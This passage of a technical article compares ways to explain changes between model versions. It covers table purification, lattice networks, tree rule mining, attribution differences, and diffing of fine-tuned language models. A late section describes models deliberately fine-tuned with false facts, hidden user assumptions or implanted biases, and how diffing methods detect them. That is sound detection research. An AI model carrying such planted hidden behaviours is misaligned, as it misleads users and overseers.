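| Effect of raising x from 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Interaction when both are 1 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

Every number has changed, although the two models are the same function. To avoid this, we have to purify both versions under the same distribution. Lengerich and colleagues try three in their experiments: equal weights, the training data, and a mixture of the two. They consider the true distribution of inputs the right one, but nobody knows it exactly. It's sensible to purify both versions once with the old inputs and once with the new ones, and to check whether the conclusion depends on the choice.

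Purification is linear, so if the two versions have the same structure, we can subtract their parameters and purify only the differences. In the listing example from earlier, the four differences were 0, +0.2, 0 and −0.1. If the inputs are spread evenly, these split into an average rise of 0.025, a title effect that is 0.05 stronger, a street effect that is 0.15 weaker, and an interaction of −0.075 where title and street agree and +0.075 where they don't. The lost interaction, which was easy to overlook in the raw list, now has its own entry.

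Both versions must also use the same output scale. The product of two inputs contains an interaction, but its logarithm is a sum of two separate effects, so purifying the logarithm leaves no interaction term.

The main limit on purification is the number of inputs per table. A two-input table splits into four parts (an intercept, two single effects and one interaction), but a nine-input table can split into 512. Purification is therefore most useful for models whose tables have few inputs.

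### Insurance prices

The pricing model by Laub and colleagues fits this description. It predicts the logarithm of expected claims as a constant plus weighted components for single inputs and selected pairs of inputs. Neural networks supply most components, and tables supply those that must be monotonic. Raising a component's contribution to the sum by 0.1 multiplies the predicted claims by about 1.105, whatever the other inputs are. Each component's weight is learned, so the reader has to multiply a table's parameters by its weight before comparing two versions.

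In a test on 50,000 artificial claims with ten inputs, the selection procedure found the eight inputs that mattered and all three real interactions. The model's error, measured by negative log-likelihood, was 1.65, compared with 1.69 for a standard additive model and 2.16 for an ordinary neural network. On 163,212 Belgian motor policies, its error was 0.3788, compared with 0.3795 for the neural network and 0.3803 for the linear model that insurers traditionally use.

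Laub and colleagues chose tables partly for their readable parameters, but their two-input table appears only in the artificial test. The model for the Belgian data has just one table, a curve for the customer's claims record, because none of the selected pairs included the claims record. The study shows that tables can work inside an accurate pricing model, but it doesn't test whether anyone can read a two-input table of real insurance data.

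The Belgian results also suggest that effects can move between components. When the researchers added five pair components, the separate effects of the policyholder's age, the car's age, latitude and longitude became less important. The researchers think these inputs are more informative in pairs, but part of the separate effects may also have moved into the pair components.

To discourage this, they centre every component and penalise overlap between a single effect and its interactions, measured by the average of their product. This is weaker than purification. For example, let x and y vary evenly and independently from −1 to 1, and suppose the model computes x + (x² − 1/3) + xy. The term x² − 1/3 could be assigned to the effect of x or to the interaction. The average product is zero either way, so the penalty allows both, whereas purification always assigns the term to the effect of x.

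### Curves that differ by region

A recent alternative replaces two-input tables with sets of curves. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) describes a model called CALM, which has one or more curves for each input and uses simple conditions on the other inputs to select which curve applies. For example, in a model of bicycle rentals, the hour has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 am, the hour adds 246 rentals to the prediction on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off.

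On 24 datasets, CALM was clearly more accurate than an additive model without interactions on 11 and clearly less accurate on none. Compared with a model that included two-input interactions, it was clearly less accurate on 11 and more accurate on one. CALM added about eight curves to the simple additive model, while the model with interactions added about 15 two-input surfaces.

In one study, 25 participants correctly answered 54% of questions about the effect of the hour when they used CALM's curves, compared with 34% when they used curves and heatmaps from the model with interactions. Heatmaps are a natural way to display two-input tables, so these tables may also be hard to read. But the researchers did not vary the order of the two conditions, so practice may explain some of the gap. Participants also read only one version of each model, so the study did not test whether they could compare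 versions.

Retraining can change the regions, which makes the curves harder to compare. The researchers refitted CALM five times, each time leaving out a different fifth of the data. All five versions had the same region structure for only 71% of the inputs. For the rest, there might be no matching curves to subtract.

Even with identical regions, the numbers may not be unique. Suppose two thirds of the rental data come from working days. We could raise the hour's working-day curve by 10 and lower its day-off curve by 20, then lower the separate effect of a working day by 10 and raise that of a day off by 20. The predictions stay the same, and both inputs' effects still average zero, as the model requires. The researchers leave the question of uniqueness to future work.

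### Multiplying instead of adding

Factoring a table also reduces the number of parameters. *Monotonic Kronecker-Factored Lattice* (Morioka, Louidor and Bakst, 2021) stores a short list of factors for each input and calculates the value at a vertex by multiplying one factor from each list. The function is a product of one-input curves. With 20 inputs and two grid values each, the table needs 40 parameters instead of about a million.

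On the Adult data, a factored model with 14 inputs had 226 parameters, including its calibrators, and reached a test accuracy of 86.1%. Ordinary tables with 16,552 parameters reached 85.5% with multilinear interpolation and 85.7% with simplex interpolation. The factored model used a finer grid, with four values per input, so its 56 factors define a table with 268 million vertices.

Different factors can give the same outputs. If x has the factors 1 and 2 and y has 3 and 5, the four vertex values are their products, 3, 6, 5 and 10. Doubling both of x's factors and halving both of y's changes all four stored numbers but none of these values. For a single factored table, we can remove this ambiguity by dividing each list by its first factor, provided that factor isn't zero, and putting the product of the divisors in front. In this example, that gives 3 × (1, 2) × (1, 1.67). A difference between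 two versions' factors then shows how a ratio has changed.

A single product is restrictive. For example, if it increases in two or more inputs, it can't change sign. Morioka and colleagues therefore also add up several factored tables, and prove that enough of them can represent any multilinear table. On a task with 24 inputs, 100 factored tables with 19,520 parameters in total reached 69.5% accuracy, compared with 69.2% to 69.3% for ensembles of ordinary tables with 102,619 parameters. But a sum of products can have many equivalent sets of factors, so dividing by the first factor is no longer enough to make the factors comparable. It is safer to compare the vertex values, calculating them only where they're needed.

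### Stacking tables in layers

Deep lattice networks go furthest from the original idea of a table as a list of outputs. In *Deep Lattice Networks and Partial Monotonic Functions*, You, Ding and colleagues (2017) alternate three kinds of layer: calibrators, ensembles of tables, and linear embeddings, which mix their inputs into weighted sums. Their usual design has six layers. The gains over ensembles built with Crystals were small, and the networks needed many more parameters:

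| Task | Ensemble: test result | Ensemble: parameters | Deep network: test result | Deep network: parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying what a user wants | 72.0% | 15,840 | 72.5% | 27,903 |
| Adult | 85.9% | 3,360 | 86.1% | 40,549 |
| Judging whether a result is useful | 65.1% | 9,920 | 65.3% | 81,051 |
| Predicting a rater's score (squared error) | 1.2109 | 1,980 | 1.2096 | 81,601 |

According to TensorFlow, the parameters of each layer are outputs of that layer. They are much less informative than parameters that are outputs of the whole model. If a table's input is 0.6 times the title similarity plus 0.4 times the street similarity, many different pairs of listings give the same value, so a vertex no longer corresponds to one known case. Later layers also transform the table's output.

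The parameters are not unique either. If a one-input table stores (0, 1) and feeds a second table that stores (0.2, 0.8), reversing them to (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.2) changes all four numbers but not the model's output. Monotonicity constraints can rule out this reversal, but swapping two tables in a layer, along with their connections, still leaves the output unchanged, as it does with hidden units in a neural network.

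You et al. identify one case in which the network is equivalent to a single table. The network must use multilinear interpolation with no calibrators or embeddings between the layers, and the tables that feed into another table must not share any inputs. The next table then never multiplies a raw input by itself, so the result stays multilinear. We can run such a network at every corner and compare the outputs as usual. The networks in their experiments don't meet these conditions because they rely on calibrators and embeddings for flexibility.

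The solar forecasting model in *Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting of non-parametric CDFs with Deep Lattice Networks* adds another obstacle to comparison, because a recurrent neural network first condenses four days of hourly data, with 246 inputs per hour, into a smaller set of values for the tables. Each table has one more input for the quantile to forecast, such as the level that sunlight has a 90% chance of staying below. Monotonicity guarantees that a higher quantile never gets a lower forecast. When an unconstrained neural network replaced the tables, it broke this rule in about 3% of cases, and its average error was not significantly different.

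The quantile input has a clear meaning, so a reader knows which way the forecast moves as it changes. The other table inputs come from the recurrent network, and their meaning depends on what that network has learned. Retraining can change the meaning of these inputs as well as the tables, and then values stored at the same position in the two models no longer refer to the same case. The researchers mention better explainability only as a possible benefit of a version without such a network in front of the tables.

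## How are model changes explained when parameters cannot be compared?

Most models in use are not look-up tables, and the differences between their parameters are not interpretable. Analysts usually compare behaviour instead, by giving both versions the same inputs and summarising where and how the outputs differ. This works for almost any pair of models, but the conclusions depend on which inputs the analysts tried.

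### Why subtracting network weights fails

A neural network with one input x and two hidden units, max(0, x) and max(0, x − 1), might output 2 times the first unit minus 3 times the second. Listing the units in the opposite order changes their offsets from (0, −1) to (−1, 0) and the output weights from (2, −3) to (−3, 2). Subtracting the old parameters from the new ones gives −1, +1, −5 and +5, although the function is the same.

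*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) counts about 10^3498 ways to reorder the units of a network with three layers of 512 units without changing the function it computes. The random seed determines which ordering training produces. According to *DeepWeightFlow* (2026), the channels of image networks and the attention heads of transformers can also be reordered without changing the function.

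Matching hidden units between networks can undo much of the reordering. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) describes each hidden unit by its incoming and outgoing weights and matches units with similar descriptions before comparing networks. A standard algorithm finds the best match quickly for networks with one hidden layer, but Ainsworth and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard with more layers, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Their approximate method usually takes seconds to a few minutes. Other symmetries remain after matching. For example, doubling everything that enters one of the units above and halving its output weight leaves the function unchanged.

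Even perfectly matched weights would be hard to interpret, because a weight is not the output at any known input. Suppose retraining changes the −3 above to −2. The output stays the same for x up to 1 and rises by x − 1 after that, which is a rise of 9 at x = 10. To work this out, a reader needs both the changed weight and the unit's offset. In a deep network, the effect also depends on the layers before and after the unit.

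Decision trees, like look-up tables, can be compared exactly. *An Approach to Evaluating Learning Algorithms for Decision Trees* (2020) runs two trees in parallel and lists every combination of leaves at which they give different answers. If there are none, the trees are equivalent. *A Study of the Learnability of Relational Properties* (2019) computes the share of all possible inputs on which two trees differ, without using any data. Exact comparison gets much harder when a model combines many trees. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites a proof that even deciding whether one tree is equivalent to a given ensemble is NP-hard.

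### Rules for where two models disagree

As Nair, Mattetti and colleagues point out in *What Changed?*, a retrained model can treat some groups differently without any change in overall accuracy. One way to find these groups is to train a third model to predict where the first two disagree. Rida, Lesot and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules*, do this with a method called DeltaXplainer:

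1. Pool the training inputs of both classifiers.
2. Label each input 1 if the classifiers disagree and 0 if they agree.
3. Fit a decision tree to these labels.
4. Turn each branch that predicts disagreement into a rule.

They tested it on random forests before and after retraining, where the new data contained an artificial disturbance. These are the results for a dataset on electricity prices, with no limit on the size of the tree:

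| Disturbance in the new data | Share of disagreements found | Share of predicted disagreements that were real | Number of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small random noise | 39% | 39% | 62 |
| Shuffled values | 51% | 55% | 550 |
| Large shift in several inputs | 84% | 86% | 45 |

Requiring each rule to cover at least 1% of the examples cut the last row to about eight rules, which still found 82% of the disagreements. For the small noise, the same requirement left two rules, which found only 25%. The tree was still 95% accurate in that case because the forests agreed on most inputs, so a tree could be right nearly every time by always predicting agreement. The method therefore describes large, concentrated changes well but can miss most of a subtle one.

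The rules are easy to read. In an artificial loan dataset, one rule covered applicants with a salary above about 170,825, an education level of at most 6.17 and an age over 109. The ages are unrealistic because the researchers had shifted all three inputs. The rules correctly described the region where the shifted data lay.

A list of rules does not show how either model reaches its decisions. *Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models* (Haldar, Saha and colleagues, 2023) therefore imitates both models with a joint tree. The tree uses the same splits for both models for as long as possible, then branches into a separate subtree for each. The rules come from pairs of leaves with different predictions.

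On 13 datasets, with two pairs of models for each, the joint trees needed 21 rules on average, compared with 337 for two trees fitted separately. The joint trees predicted disagreements about as precisely, but found 23% fewer of the real ones. Results varied widely between cases. For one pair of models on the Adult income data, 18 rules found 88% of the disagreements, while for another pair, on a dataset of waveforms, the rules found 2%.

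In their case study, a team had adjusted an advertising model because it predicted too many purchases among people who did not own their homes. The joint tree showed that the adjustment had made this problem worse for some non-homeowners under 25 or over 34, because the adjusted model predicted purchases for them and the old model had not.

### Same answer, different reasons

Two models can give the same answer for different reasons, and rules that describe where the models disagree can't reveal this. In *Contrastive Explanations for Explaining Model Adaptations*, Artelt, Hinder and colleagues (2021) find the smallest change to an example that would alter each model's decision, and compare these changes.

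Of the listing tables used earlier, neither the old nor the new one matches two businesses on the same street whose titles have a similarity of 0.2, given a threshold of 0.5. But the new table requires stronger evidence from the titles. Their similarity would have to rise to 0.40 for a match, compared with 0.33 under the old table.

For linear classifiers without an offset, the smallest change to an example that flips its class is perpendicular to the decision boundary. Artelt and colleagues prove that if two such models classify an example the same way, comparing the directions of their smallest changes to that one example gives the angle between the models' weight vectors. For other models the comparison is only local, so the choice of examples matters. Artelt and colleagues therefore rank examples by how much the two models' explanations differ.

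One test fitted a linear model to house prices in areas with low levels of nitrogen oxides, then refitted it with the remaining areas included. The input changes needed to reach a target price differed between the two models almost entirely in the nitrogen oxide level, as they should have. In a second test, on phone sensor data, the explanations changed for two plausible sensor axes, but the right answer was unknown. *ReasonX* (2026) applies a similar idea to two small decision trees trained on separate halves of the Adult data. Some of the rules for changing the first tree's decision did not fully hold for the second.

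### Subtracting attributions

An attribution is a number that measures how much one input contributed to one output. *Delta-Audit* (Hemmat and Fatemi, 2025) calculates it by setting the input to a typical value and measuring how far the score drops. It does this for both versions of a model and subtracts. This gives one difference per input for each example, regardless of the models' internal structure.

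They also check whether these differences add up to the actual change in the score. We can try this on the listing pair at (0.9, 0.2), taking 0.5 as the typical value of both inputs:

| Input | Old attribution | New attribution | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title similarity | 0.144 | 0.200 | +0.056 |
| Street similarity | −0.141 | −0.060 | +0.081 |
| Sum | 0.003 | 0.140 | +0.137 |

The score actually rose by 0.126. One reason for the gap is that the change contains an interaction, which this method can count under both inputs. Another is that attributions leave out any change in the score at the typical values. If retraining added 0.1 to every score, the attributions would stay the same, so their differences would sum to zero.

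Hemmat and Fatemi ran the check in 45 settings, combining five types of model, three datasets and three updates for each type. The average gap was 0.5 for logistic regression, 0.9 for support vector machines, 5.0 for boosted trees, 18.0 for nearest neighbours and 29.6 for random forests. The two largest gaps are probably partly due to the scale. The researchers converted these two models' probabilities to log-odds, where a move from 99% to 100% raises the score from 4.6 to about 20.7, the maximum under their formula.

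The gap was exactly zero for five updates, but these are weak evidence for the method because the old and new models were essentially identical. On the wine data, for example, the update changed how many inputs a random forest considers at each split from the square root of 13 to the base-2 logarithm of 13, and both round down to three. The researchers treat these cases as sanity checks. They advise users to try another attribution method when the gap is large.

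### Descriptions written by a language model

*VERBA* (Doda, Javaji and Zhu, 2025) gives a language model a sample of inputs with two classifiers' outputs and asks it to describe the differences in words. To test the description, *VERBA* gives it to a second language model, along with new inputs and one classifier's outputs, and asks that model to predict the other classifier's outputs.

The classifiers in each pair had similar accuracy but disagreed on 15% to 30% of inputs. For decision trees trained on blood donation data, the best descriptions let the second model predict correctly in 83% of cases where the trees agreed and 70% where they disagreed. Including the trees' structure in the prompt raised these figures to 94% and 75%.

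The overall accuracy of up to 80% is weak evidence that the descriptions contained real information, because these trees disagreed on only 20% to 25% of inputs, so copying the first tree's answers would have been right 75% to 80% of the time. The 70% accuracy on inputs where the trees disagreed is better evidence, since copying would score zero there. With the structure included, overall accuracy was about 90%, clearly better than copying. The language models date from 2024, and current ones would probably write better descriptions.

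Most of these pairs came from deliberately altering a model's parameters or settings. In a further test, which is more like retraining, the two classifiers learned from different versions of the data. One version had the signs of a quarter of one input's values reversed. For logistic regression, the second language model correctly predicted 82% to 88% of the disagreements in this test when it used descriptions from two of the language models.

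### Language models before and after fine-tuning

Language models are updated often, and because their inputs are free text, nobody can list all the cases to check. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) collect two models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts. They use another language model to identify the differences between each pair of answers, group recurring differences into general statements, and test those statements on 500 new prompts.

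The method found that the newer of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables. The researchers confirmed by counting that the share of answers with a table had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. But the method missed the main change in another model, which its developers had fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman. The assumption never appeared in the answers to these prompts. Kempf and colleagues note that their evaluation can't show which real differences a method fails to find.

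*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West et al., 2026) comes closest to subtracting tables. At each point in a text, a language model gives a score to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The researchers run the original and fine-tuned models on ordinary web text, subtract the scores, and list the tokens that most often show the largest increases. A model trained on false facts about baking scores "cake" higher than the original does, even in unrelated text. When biases were deliberately added to models, the lists pointed to roughly a third of those biases without any targeted search.

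Both models must use the same set of tokens, much as two tables must share a grid. But the score differences on one text don't determine the differences on another. Kocher and colleagues found additional behaviours when they switched to text in several languages.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) learns a common set of internal features for the original and fine-tuned models, giving priority to those that change. In ten fine-tuned models, it found features that caused the new behaviour. These features are more meaningful than the weights, but a person still has to work out what each one represents.

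### What a sample of inputs can't guarantee

If two classifiers agree on 1,000 randomly chosen inputs, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than 0.3% of inputs from the same source. This bound does not apply to inputs from other sources. *Alteron* (2026) tests successive versions of text classifiers on a fixed set of examples and slightly altered copies of them. In some cases, retraining improved accuracy on the originals but made the classifier less robust to the alterations.

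Subtracting two tables with the same structure gives the exact change at every input and a limit on how far any output can move. None of the behavioural methods above gives either, but they don't need a shared grid or calibrators, and many can handle far more inputs than a table can.

### Using behavioural methods on tables

Because these methods need only inputs and outputs, they also work on two tables that are too large to read, or on models built from many tables with different calibrators. The two versions can use different inputs, as long as the sample records all of them. Scoring 10,000 examples with two 20-input tables would take about 15 milliseconds at the speed Gupta and colleagues measured for simplex interpolation. The analyst can then fit a tree to the changed decisions, or to the changes in score if those matter more.

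In the listing example, such a tree might produce the rule that decisions change when the title similarity is above 0.75 and the street similarity is below 0.3. If inputs are evenly spread, the decision changes for 87% of the pairs that fit this rule, and these account for 57% of all changed decisions. The rule is approximate, but it describes the most important group of new matches in one sentence.

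If the tables have the same structure, we can calculate the exact range of score changes in the region that the rule describes. With multilinear interpolation and two grid values per input, the largest and smallest changes occur at corners of that region. Here the changes at the four corners are 0.15, 0.20, 0.0825 and 0.11, so every score in the region rises by between 0.0825 and 0.20. With 20 inputs the region has about a million corners, which a computer can check easily. The analyst uses the sample to find the region, but the bounds hold for every input in it, including those that the sample missed.

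If the models' structures differ too much for this calculation, the analyst has to test the rule on new examples. To rule out retraining noise, it's also worth checking that similar rules don't appear when comparing two models retrained on random samples of the same data.
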